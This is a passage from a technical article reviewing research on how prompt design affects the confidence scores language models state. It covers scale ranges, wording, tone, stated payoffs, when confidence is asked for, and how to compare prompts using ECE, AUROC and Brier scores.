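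The improvement in ECE is even less certain, because its size depends on how the scores are grouped. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when the researchers grouped scores into equal ranges, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when they put equal numbers of answers in each group. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Dai and Wang report an entropy (a measure of how varied the scores are) of 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the shares they report for its most common scores imply at least 1.3 bits. Prompt writers have good reason to try a scale of 0 to 20, which requires nothing extra, but not yet to assume that it will work better than 0 to 100.

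Starting the scale above zero is a worse idea. On a scale from 60 to 100, the M-ratio fell for all six main models, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The conversion may be partly responsible. The program converts a score of 90 on this scale to (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75, so it records 75% confidence even if the model still uses 90 to report 90%.

### Finer scores in a vote

When a model answers the same question several times, its confidence can also serve as a weight in a vote. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, on their eight tasks with answer options. They collected 16 replies to each question and chose the final answer in three ways:

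- A simple majority vote, with no confidence request, was right 73.1% of the time.
- A vote weighted by three phrases was right 75.3% of the time. "Very confident" counted as 3, "moderately confident" as 2 and "uncertain" as 1.
- A vote weighted by scores from 0 to 10 was right 78.3% of the time.

The finer scale did best, and its scores varied more. Variation matters because if a model gives every answer an 8, the scores can't change the result of the majority vote.

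But the weights changed along with the number of levels. Suppose ten replies choose A with moderate confidence and six choose B with high confidence. With the three phrases, these replies have weights of 2 and 3, so A wins by 20 to 18. If the same replies had scores of 5 and 9, B would win by 54 to 50. Giving the phrases weights of 5 and 9 would also make B win, without a finer scale.

Asking for confidence may also have changed the answers, since the prompt for the majority vote didn't ask for it. Zhang and colleagues present the test as an illustration with a single model. It doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every weight would leave the result of every vote unchanged. A fairer comparison would keep the 16 answers fixed, ask for a phrase and a score for each one in separate requests, and base the weight of each phrase or score on how often answers that received it were correct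 on other questions.

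## How much do the wording and tone of the request matter?

Besides a scale, a confidence prompt needs a word for what the model should report ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty") and an explanation of the ends of the scale. The prompt may also set a tone, assign the model a role, or mention rewards and penalties. Any of these choices can raise or lower the average score. They can also change how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration can correct a shift in the average but not a loss of separation.

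### Synonyms

Xia and colleagues summarized their comparison of wordings with a robustness score. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across the wordings. They then averaged these values over all the questions and subtracted the result from 1:

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $s_i$ is the standard deviation for question $i$. Only wordings that produce equivalent answers count. A robustness of 1 means the wording never affects the score.

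Robustness averaged 0.986 across ten wordings of the request for an answer and 0.913 across seven wordings of the request for confidence. A robustness of 0.913 means that if half the wordings gave a score of 0.95, the other half would typically give about 0.78.

This overstates the effect of synonyms, because most of the seven wordings also changed the scale, and two replaced it with a list of phrases. Even the "certainty" version switched to a scale from 0 to 10, and it used "certainty" in one sentence and "confidence" in the next. Only one pair, "probability" and "confidence" on a scale from 0 to 1, differs only in the synonym used.

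Converting phrases to numbers itself adds some variation. Xia and colleagues counted the top phrase, "Almost certain", as 0.95. A model that chose the top of the scale under all seven wordings would therefore get 1.00 on five of them and 0.95 on the two that use phrases. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.023, about a quarter of the average standard deviation they found, 0.087.

The lists of phrases caused most of the instability. Scores from the numeric prompts agreed more closely with each other than with scores from the phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially when the phrases had letters in front of them. But a large commercial model isn't always more consistent. When only the answer request changed, GPT-4o had a robustness of 0.962, below the average for all the models.

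High robustness also doesn't prove that the confidence scores are good, since a model that always reports 95% has a perfect robustness of 1. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 to rewordings of the answer request but an ECE of 0.61.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared two phrasings that differ much less. One told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. On 100 factual questions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models could search the web, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

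These correlations show that the two phrasings ranked the questions similarly, but a constant shift in scores doesn't affect correlation. If the second phrasing lowered every score by 0.15, the correlation would still be perfect, but a system that sends every answer below 0.80 to a human could send many more. Kale published no average scores for the two phrasings, so readers can't rule out such a shift.

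The correlations also allow sizeable differences on individual questions. At a correlation of 0.85, predicting one score from the other gives a typical error about half the spread of the scores. Some of this error may not come from the wording, because a model can give different scores to the same prompt. Running one phrasing twice would show how much of the error comes from this variation.

Some of Kale's calibration results are hard to reconcile, which is another reason for caution. The paper describes GPT-5 with web search as systematically overconfident, and reports an accuracy of 90.7% and an ECE of 0.17. But a model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.093 on average, even if it always reports complete certainty, so overconfidence alone can't explain the ECE.

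*I-CALM* measured calibration separately for each wording, which would detect a shift in the level of reported confidence. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini had nearly the same Brier score and ECE with four paraphrases of the prompt. Its ECE also stayed between 0.38 and 0.41 on confidence scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100 and 0% to 100%.

The same model answered exam questions in nine subjects, with five paraphrases for each subject. In eight subjects, ECE varied by less than 0.04 across the paraphrases. In history it ranged from 0.279 to 0.352, but some of that could be chance because there were only 381 questions. ECE varied far more between subjects than between paraphrases. It was about 0.11 in economics and 0.48 in engineering.

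A synonym or paraphrase usually seems to have a small effect if the scale and its meaning stay the same. The evidence on calibration comes from one small, old model, so the effect is still worth checking on a new one.

### Explaining the scale

Most prompts define the top of the scale as certainty that the answer is right, but they define the bottom in different ways. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) defined 0 as certainty that the answer is wrong. Kale defined it as "completely uncertain", and *I-CALM* defined it as "completely unsure".

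These definitions conflict when a model has to guess. On a yes-or-no question, half of such guesses are right, so the model should report the middle of the scale if 0 means "certainly wrong", but 0 if it means "completely uncertain". If a program then treats that 0 as a probability, the model would look badly underconfident even though it followed its instructions, because half of the answers it scored 0 would be correct.

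Asking for the probability that the answer is correct avoids this problem, which may be part of why that wording helped the small models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024. But a good definition doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used their definition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions, before training the model to report better scores. The model answered 63.1% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.346. Always reporting complete certainty would have given an ECE of 0.369, only slightly worse. The AUROC was 0.586, so the scores also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

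Asking the same model for several guesses, with a probability for each, lowered its ECE to 0.161 and raised its AUROC to 0.667. Accuracy fell slightly, to 60.2%. This request changes the task as well as the wording, because the model has to produce several answers before dividing the probability among them.

### Praise, criticism and nonsense

Zhang and colleagues tested tone by adding short remarks before the worked examples in their prompts. They used three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B, on the eight tasks with answer options. Three remarks were critical (such as "Your last answer was full of mistakes"), three were approving (such as "You are a genius") and three were irrelevant (such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). The table gives the average result for each kind.

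| Text added to the prompt | Average confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark significantly raised average confidence and lowered the correlation. Criticism raised confidence by 0.18 points, though it might lower a person's. Irrelevant remarks raised it by 0.23, so much of the effect seems to come from the presence of extra text in the prompt rather than its tone. Praise raised confidence by only 0.15 points more than irrelevant remarks did, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether that difference was significant.

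The lower correlations suggest that the remarks made the scores less informative, but only a measure based on correct answers, such as AUROC, could confirm this. The correlations may have dropped because the scores were already close to the top of the scale, so pushing them higher left less room for differences between questions.

These were also base models, which treated "You are a genius" as the start of a document to continue. Praise might have a stronger effect on a chat model, or the model might have learned to ignore it.

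The last row of the table shows an attempt to improve the scores directly. Zhang and colleagues told the models to report confidence that reflected "the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits", the probabilities a model calculates for the next token. The correlation fell slightly, but neither it nor the average changed significantly.

This isn't surprising, because a model doesn't receive its own output probabilities as text, and the instruction doesn't give it a way to find them. When it writes the score, it can still draw on the internal computation behind its answer.

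### Roles

Many prompts begin by assigning a role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". A role could affect the confidence a model reports even if it doesn't improve the answers, because experts and beginners express themselves differently in the text that models learn from. One of the approving remarks, which told the model it was "very reliable at solving this task", came close to assigning a role. But the published results combine it with two other remarks, so its own effect is unknown.

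SteerConf, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe briefly, deliberately varies how cautious the model should be and combines the resulting scores.

To test how a role affects reported confidence, a researcher could ask a model for its confidence in the same answers under three prompts. One would tell the model that it is an expert, another that it is a beginner, and the third would start with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Using the same answers ensures that the role can't raise the scores by improving the answers, and the irrelevant sentence helps separate the role's effect from that of extra text. If the expert role raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally, it has changed only their level. If it raises the scores of right answers more, the scores also separate right answers from wrong ones better.

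### Stated rewards and penalties

*I-CALM* tested whether a model reports its uncertainty better when the prompt explains how answers are scored. The user's message set the score at 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also told the model to follow "I don't know" with a best guess, and to rate its confidence in each answer or guess from 0 to 1. A system prompt added five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

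The points were only words in the prompt. Nothing kept score, and the model's weights didn't change.

The researchers compared the full prompt with a plain confidence prompt, which had the same option to decline but no points or principles. To make the comparison fair, they selected the highest-confidence answers under the plain prompt, matching the number the model had chosen to give under the full prompt. The table shows the results on PopQA. ECE covers all the questions, including those the model first declined.

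| Model | Share answered | Wrong answers, plain prompt | Wrong answers, full prompt | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.172 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.389 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.533 | 0.446 |

The identity of the first model is uncertain, because the paper calls it GPT-5 mini but lists it under the identifier for GPT-5.5.

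Calibration improved in all three models, but the full prompt clearly helped only Llama 3 8B to withhold wrong answers. It made no reliable difference to Gemini and did worse than a simple cut-off with GPT-5 mini. The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 28.7% in how well the models chose which answers to withhold. That figure averages a fall of 8% and rises of 16% and 78%, so it mostly reflects Llama's improvement. The same pattern appeared on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of questions.

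Most of the gain in calibration came from the points, at least for GPT-5 mini. Removing the points raised its ECE from 0.10 to 0.17, while removing the principles raised it only to 0.12. This is probably because the points made the model say "I don't know" more often, and its best guesses after that typically had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.4.

When the researchers removed the confidence request but kept the points and principles, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered also fell from 56% to 25%.

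The points depend on whether the model answers and whether it is right, not on the confidence it reports, so they give it no incentive to report its confidence honestly. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points on average. This exceeds the 0.4 points for declining only if $p$ is above 0.7, so to maximize its points, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure.

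GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to have made this calculation. The researchers tried some extreme payoffs, and the table compares the results with the cut-off that each set of payoffs implies.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer only if more than | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% sure | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% sure | 40.0% | 94.2% |
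| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% sure | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect, although it should have made the model decline nearly everything. A reward of 40 points for declining had a strong effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of its correct answers, even though each earned at most 1 point. It seems to have treated the reward as a hint to say "I don't know" more often. A prompt writer therefore can't set a precise cut-off by choosing the payoffs, and has to measure how the model responds to them.

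Real rewards during training work differently. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward that depends on the reported confidence $c$:

$$R=\begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.9 gets it an average reward of 0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1 = −0.76, while reporting 0.7 gets −0.61. The average is highest at 0.7, so the model does best by being honest. Training adjusts the model's weights towards whatever got more reward, so the model never has to work out the best strategy from a description. GPT-5 mini's response to the extreme payoffs gives little reason to expect that a model would follow the same rule if a prompt stated it.

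### Which changes are worth making?

Praise and stray remarks raise the scores and probably make them less informative, so they are best left out. Stating payoffs can lower the scores enough to improve calibration, which helps when there are no labelled questions for recalibration. However, the effect of payoffs on how informative the scores are varies too much between models to rely on without a test. Of the changes described here, asking for several guesses has the best evidence of improving both the level of the scores and how informative they are, though that evidence comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model.

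If an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a toaster, can change the average score, a recalibration correction fitted with one prompt may be wrong after someone edits an apparently unrelated part of that prompt. It is safer to refit the correction whenever any text before the confidence request changes.

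## Does it matter when confidence is asked for and whose answer is rated?

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before it answers, along with the answer, later in the same conversation, or in a new conversation that contains only a question and a proposed answer. They can also ask for several candidate answers, or for step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives an invented example of each, similar to prompts that researchers have tested.

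| Sequence | Sample prompt | Text before the score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | "Don't answer yet. How likely are you to get this question right?" | The question |
| With the answer | "Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct." | The question and the guess |
| Later in the conversation | "Give your best guess." Then, in a new message: "How likely is your guess to be correct?" | The question, the guess and the second request |
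| Fresh call | "Here are a question and a proposed answer. How likely is the answer to be correct?" | The question and the answer, both from the user |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct." | The question and at least one guess |
| Reasoning first | "Think step by step, then give your answer and the probability that it is correct." | The question, the reasoning and the answer |

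A score that comes before the answer describes the question. Liu and colleagues asked for this kind of score in UnknownBench, where the prompt requests the model's confidence "about how to answer" a question. A later score describes one particular answer. The two are related by

$$P(\text{correct}\mid q)=\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,P(\text{correct}\mid q,a)$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ runs over the answers the model might give. Suppose that on some kind of question, a model gives its first choice 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time, and that these are right 80% and 20% of the time. The ideal score before the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. After the answer, it is 0.8 or 0.2. Both kinds of score can be perfectly calibrated, but only the later one can flag the second choice. The earlier score is more useful for deciding whether the model should attempt the question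 at all.

### With the answer or after it

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a probability either in the same reply as its guess or in a second message. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE, which they describe as an average of "(squared)" errors, so the values may not be comparable with those from other papers.

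| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, score with it | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, score in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, scores with them | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, scores in a second message | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Reasoning and one guess, score in a second message | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

With one guess, asking later was worse on all three sets. The cause is unclear, and the published comparison covers only this one old model, although the study also tested GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B. But asking later makes formatting easier, and the request can't affect the answer because the model has already written it.

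Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested having the model rate the answer in a fresh call, on the theory that people find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own. For GPT-4, this had the most consistent advantage over a plain request for an answer and a confidence score. But the prompt in the fresh call also told the model to analyze the answer before rating it, so the analysis may have helped more than the fresh call itself.

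### Several candidate answers

The idea of asking for several guesses also comes from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. In tests by Tian and colleagues, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056 for GPT-4 and from 0.204 to 0.048 for Claude 2. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

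The order of the reply makes the psychological explanation less convincing. When the model gave its guesses and probabilities together, the format had it rate the first guess before writing any alternatives. When GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rated its four guesses in a second message, calibration was worse on two of the three sets. Perhaps asking for four probabilities is enough to lower the first one, since together they shouldn't exceed 100%.

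Recalibration can provide much of the benefit of asking for four guesses. After temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single fitted number, GPT-4's expected calibration error on SciQ was 0.084 with one guess and 0.059 with four, so the advantage of four guesses shrank from 0.145 to 0.025.

Xiong and colleagues also found that several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. The table shows their results averaged over five sets of questions, on mathematics, dates, common sense, law and business ethics.

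| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 51% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning first | 67% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning with a confidence for each step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Several guesses | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The prompt that produced the best confidence scores also produced the least accurate answers, probably because it didn't let the model reason before answering. On GSM8K math problems, GPT-3.5 got 23% right when it listed several guesses and 80% when it reasoned first.

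Later results are mixed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues roughly halved the ECE of Llama-3-8B by using several guesses, but Yang and colleagues found that ranked guesses helped large models and harmed small ones.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave nine models the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones to choose from, instead of asking them to produce their own. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.750 to 0.320.

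Most of this improvement came from better answers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, as expected when the list includes the correct answer. Its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 79%, assuming its calibration errors were all overconfidence. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the list slightly worsened calibration for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. In practice, the list may not include the correct answer, so a real system would gain less.

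### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning affects calibration in much the same way. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 80% and lowered its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 94% to 90%. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so the confidence scores became worse at distinguishing the remaining mistakes from correct answers.

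GPT-4 is a more extreme case. After reasoning, it got 93.6% of these problems right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its identical scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When reasoning made the answers worse, calibration also got worse. On business ethics, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 61% and its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30.

Tian and colleagues tried three ways of adding reasoning to their prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, including one that put the reasoning just before the confidence score instead of before the guess. None consistently lowered expected calibration error (ECE).

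When the prompt asked for a confidence at each step, the final score was the product of these values. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵ = 0.77. The product falls with every added step, even a harmless one, so it partly measures how long the reasoning is.

In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-3 for relevant facts, then the sources of those facts, then its reasoning, and finally an answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.303 to 0.228. The researchers calculated this from token probabilities and left out stated confidence because it had done so poorly in an earlier comparison.

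The staged prompt also led the model to add unrequested remarks, such as "not yet sufficient evidence", to 8.8% of its answers, compared with 3.9% after ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These remarks were a useful warning, since only 25% of the answers with them were correct, compared with 67% of the others.

The order of the answer and the score in the visible reply probably matters less for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Such a model may reach an answer and check it before writing either one. Yoon and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. But long reasoning doesn't guarantee informative scores, as *Prefix Consistency* showed with its five reasoning models.

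### The model's answer or the user's?

When a model rates an answer later in the same conversation, the answer is in the model's own turn, whereas in a fresh call it is in the user's message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this placement affects the score, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

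For every question in their MMLU test, the researchers put each of the four options either in the model's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. They then asked for a percentage, one of seven phrases, or a true-or-false judgment, for which they used the probability of "true". The table shows how much higher the results were when the option was in the model's turn.

| | True or false | Percentage | Phrase |
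|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, six open models | +0.158 | +0.181 | +0.268 |
| ECE, six open models | +0.098 | +0.179 | +0.261 |
| Average confidence, GPT-5.2 | +0.076 | +0.112 | +0.222 |
| ECE, GPT-5.2 | +0.077 | +0.087 | +0.113 |

The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, confidence rose by 0.015 in the larger Llama model and by 0.354 in the larger Qwen3 model. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, where average confidence rose by 0.075 to 0.196. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

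The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a score. In the experiment, this lowered the average ECE for percentages from 0.608 to 0.429, close to the 0.393 of the same models' base versions. For phrases, it lowered the average from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base versions' 0.340. Kumar and colleagues' third-person wording, which described the answer as another model's, is a milder form of the same idea.

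Even with the remedy, the scores were poor. The Brier score was 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Reporting 25% for every option would score 0.1875, so only the phrases did better, and only slightly. A model's confidence in the four options should also add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

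The test changed the wording of the request as well as the apparent author. The request referred to "your answer" when the option was in the model's turn and to "the answer" otherwise. This difference could account for part of the effect.

It is unclear whether the higher confidence was a mistake. The researchers suggest that the model treats any answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. This is a fair inference in ordinary use, because a model usually writes answers that it finds probable. But it was false for most of the options in the experiment, because the model would not have chosen them. The results may therefore overstate the harm to scores for answers that the model did choose. Moving an answer into the user's message is still worth testing on real answers, because it takes little more than an extra call.

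### Does the request change the answer?

When the confidence request comes with the question, the model reads it before answering, so it could change the answer or the token confidence in it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the request from their prompts on all eight tasks with answer options. Accuracy in the table is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

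| Models and prompt | Token confidence with request | Without | Accuracy with request | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, scale explained once at the top | 0.569 | 0.617 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Base, scale repeated after each question | 0.596 | 0.617 | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.367 | 0.370 |

None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Token confidence rose significantly in the base models and stayed about the same in the instruction-tuned ones.

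Something other than the confidence request may have lowered the base models' token confidence. The prompts that omitted the request also omitted the example scores, and one omitted the whole opening block of instructions. Token confidence shifted more with that prompt (0.048 compared with 0.021), which suggests that the other missing text may have mattered.

Models can also give different answers even when their accuracy is equal. Kim and Kang had five models answer the same questions under a confidence prompt and under a prompt that asked only for a short guess. The text of the two answers differed for 59.5% of the questions. Many of these may be the same answer worded differently, so the share of real changes is unknown.

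### Which kind of confidence looks better?

Kim and Kang's main experiment avoids this problem because it holds the answers fixed and changes only the text before them. For each combination of five models and four sets of questions, they calculated the gap between the two kinds of confidence:

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{verbalized}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{token}}$$

When token confidence was read after the bare question, the gap averaged 0.304 in size. Reading it after the confidence prompt instead moved the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. The equivalent gap in AUROC was 0.145 and moved by 0.189. On each measure, the kind of confidence that did better clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations.

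A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose stated confidence is always 0.90, while token confidence is 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the confidence prompt, both close to the averages in the experiment. The table gives the distance between each score and the accuracy.

| Score | 80% of answers correct | 30% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
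| Token confidence after the bare question, 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Token confidence after the confidence prompt, 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Whether stated confidence or token confidence is better calibrated depends on how hard the questions are and on the text before the answer. On the easy questions, stated confidence is much better calibrated than token confidence after the bare question, but slightly worse than token confidence after the confidence prompt. On the hard questions, token confidence is better calibrated in both cases, but by much less after the confidence prompt.

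The experiment showed the same pattern. The confidence prompt improved the calibration of token confidence in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%. The changes cancelled out on average, so the mean ECE of token confidence was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the confidence prompt (0.308).

The best-known result from 2023, by Tian and colleagues, is that a model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than its own probabilities. They estimated those probabilities by sampling ten answers to a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. Their comparison is valid for that baseline, but a different baseline might have reversed the result.

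When Kim and Kang added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time, the instruction to give only a short guess caused most of the shift. It raised the AUROC of token confidence by 0.109, while the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002. After a bare question, a chat model probably tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer such as "Paris" can have a low probability even when the full sentence would almost certainly name Paris. The probability request did raise token confidence itself, from 0.663 to 0.732.

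The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. It was much smaller when the models chose a lettered option, except in Qwen3.5-9B. This fits the small changes in Zhang and colleagues' ablation, which also used answer options. For a model that rates its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer.

### Rating supplied answers

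In the same study, Kim and Kang tested how stated confidence varies with the answer. They put an answer where the model's guess would normally go and let the model write only the probability. They didn't say who had written the answer.

The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted names for each answer, the standard name got 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list. Across the tests, a correct answer got only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got less confidence in 22% of these pairs and the same confidence in 46%. The models gave obviously unsuitable answers low scores, 0.183 on average.

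When a model had answered wrongly, it also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the correct answer. Both wrong answers were in the same place in the prompt, so the apparent author can't explain the difference. The model may simply rate its own answer as more plausible, which is presumably why it gave that answer. Copying the answer into the user's message or a fresh call wouldn't remove this bias, because the same model would still be rating the same answer.

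## How should competing prompts be compared?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. With prompt A, it reports 70% confidence in every answer. With prompt B, it reports 95% for 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 75% for the other 50, of which 25 are correct.

Prompt A has an ECE of 0, because 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are correct. Prompt B is overconfident in both groups, so its ECE is

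$$\tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.90-0.95|+\tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.50-0.75|=0.15$$

The AUROC gives the opposite verdict. Under prompt A every answer ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under prompt B, the 70 correct and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and ties in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{1125+\tfrac12\times 850}{2100}\approx 0.74$$

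| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70% | 95% and 75% | 90% and 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| Errors found by checking 50 answers | 15 on average | 25 | 25 |

Prompt B is more useful for deciding which answers to check. Someone with time to check 50 answers would choose the ones given 75% confidence and find 25 of the 30 errors. Prompt A gives no reason to check one answer before another.

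Prompt B's levels are also easy to correct by recalibration, which would replace 95% with 90% and 75% with 50%. This would bring the ECE to zero if the same rates hold on new questions. Recalibration can't help prompt A, because it would have to replace every 70% with the same number. Yang and colleagues call a constant score like this "barely informative", however well calibrated it is.

Good ranking and poor calibration also occur together in practice. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), models from three families proposed solutions in an evolutionary search and stated how likely each proposal was to succeed. The family whose confidence ranked the proposals best also had the worst calibration, with a median ECE of 0.652.

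### What each measure misses

A useless prompt can look good on any one of the common measures. Prompt A would have a perfect parse rate, perfect stability across paraphrases and a perfect ECE, and a prompt that produced random numbers would have a wide spread of scores.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | Whether replies contain a readable score | A constant score is always readable |
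| Distinct scores and standard deviation | Whether the model uses more of the scale | Random scores vary too |
| AUROC | Whether correct answers have higher scores | All the scores can be far too high |
| ECE | Whether the scores match accuracy | A constant score can match it exactly |
| Variation across paraphrases | Whether the score survives rewording | A constant score never varies |

Yang and colleagues measure spread by the number of distinct scores and their variance. More spread isn't necessarily better. Prompt B produces only two distinct scores, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but they still identify most of the errors. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, some elaborate prompts spread the scores out, but the models still reported high confidence in wrong answers.

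Yang and colleagues also check whether the scores change with the kind of question. They compare the distribution of scores on one set of questions with the distribution on all sets together:

$$D=\sum_c P_{\text{set}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{set}}(c)}{P_{\text{all}}(c)}$$

Here $P_{\text{set}}(c)$ is the share of answers in one set that have score $c$, and $P_{\text{all}}(c)$ is the share across all sets. If $D$ is zero for every set, the model is equally confident on easy and hard questions, which is a bad sign. But a high $D$ doesn't show that the scores moved the right way, since $D$ would also be high if the model were more confident on the hard questions.

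The mix of questions can also inflate the AUROC. If all of prompt B's 95% scores were on geography and all its 75% scores on chemistry, the AUROC would be 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each subject. The scores would reflect only the model's lower accuracy in chemistry. AUROC is therefore worth calculating within each subject as well as overall.

Paraphrase tests can reword either the confidence request, as in Xia and colleagues' robustness score, or the question. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) reworded the question in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, testing eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They had a model write ten paraphrases of each question or statement, then dropped repeats and any that changed the meaning, which left about eight of each. Confidence was often unstable across these paraphrases, so a user who rephrases a question could get a different score for the same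 fact.

### A procedure

These steps work for most comparisons of confidence prompts.

1. **Decide what the scores are for.** If staff will check the least confident answers, the main measure should be AUROC, or the share of errors among the answers they would check. If users will read the number, it should be calibration. Make this choice before seeing any results.
2. **Collect labelled questions.** They should resemble the real ones and include both easy and hard cases. If the model gets 97% of 300 questions right, the AUROC depends on just nine wrong answers. Set about half the questions aside as a test set, and use the rest for development.
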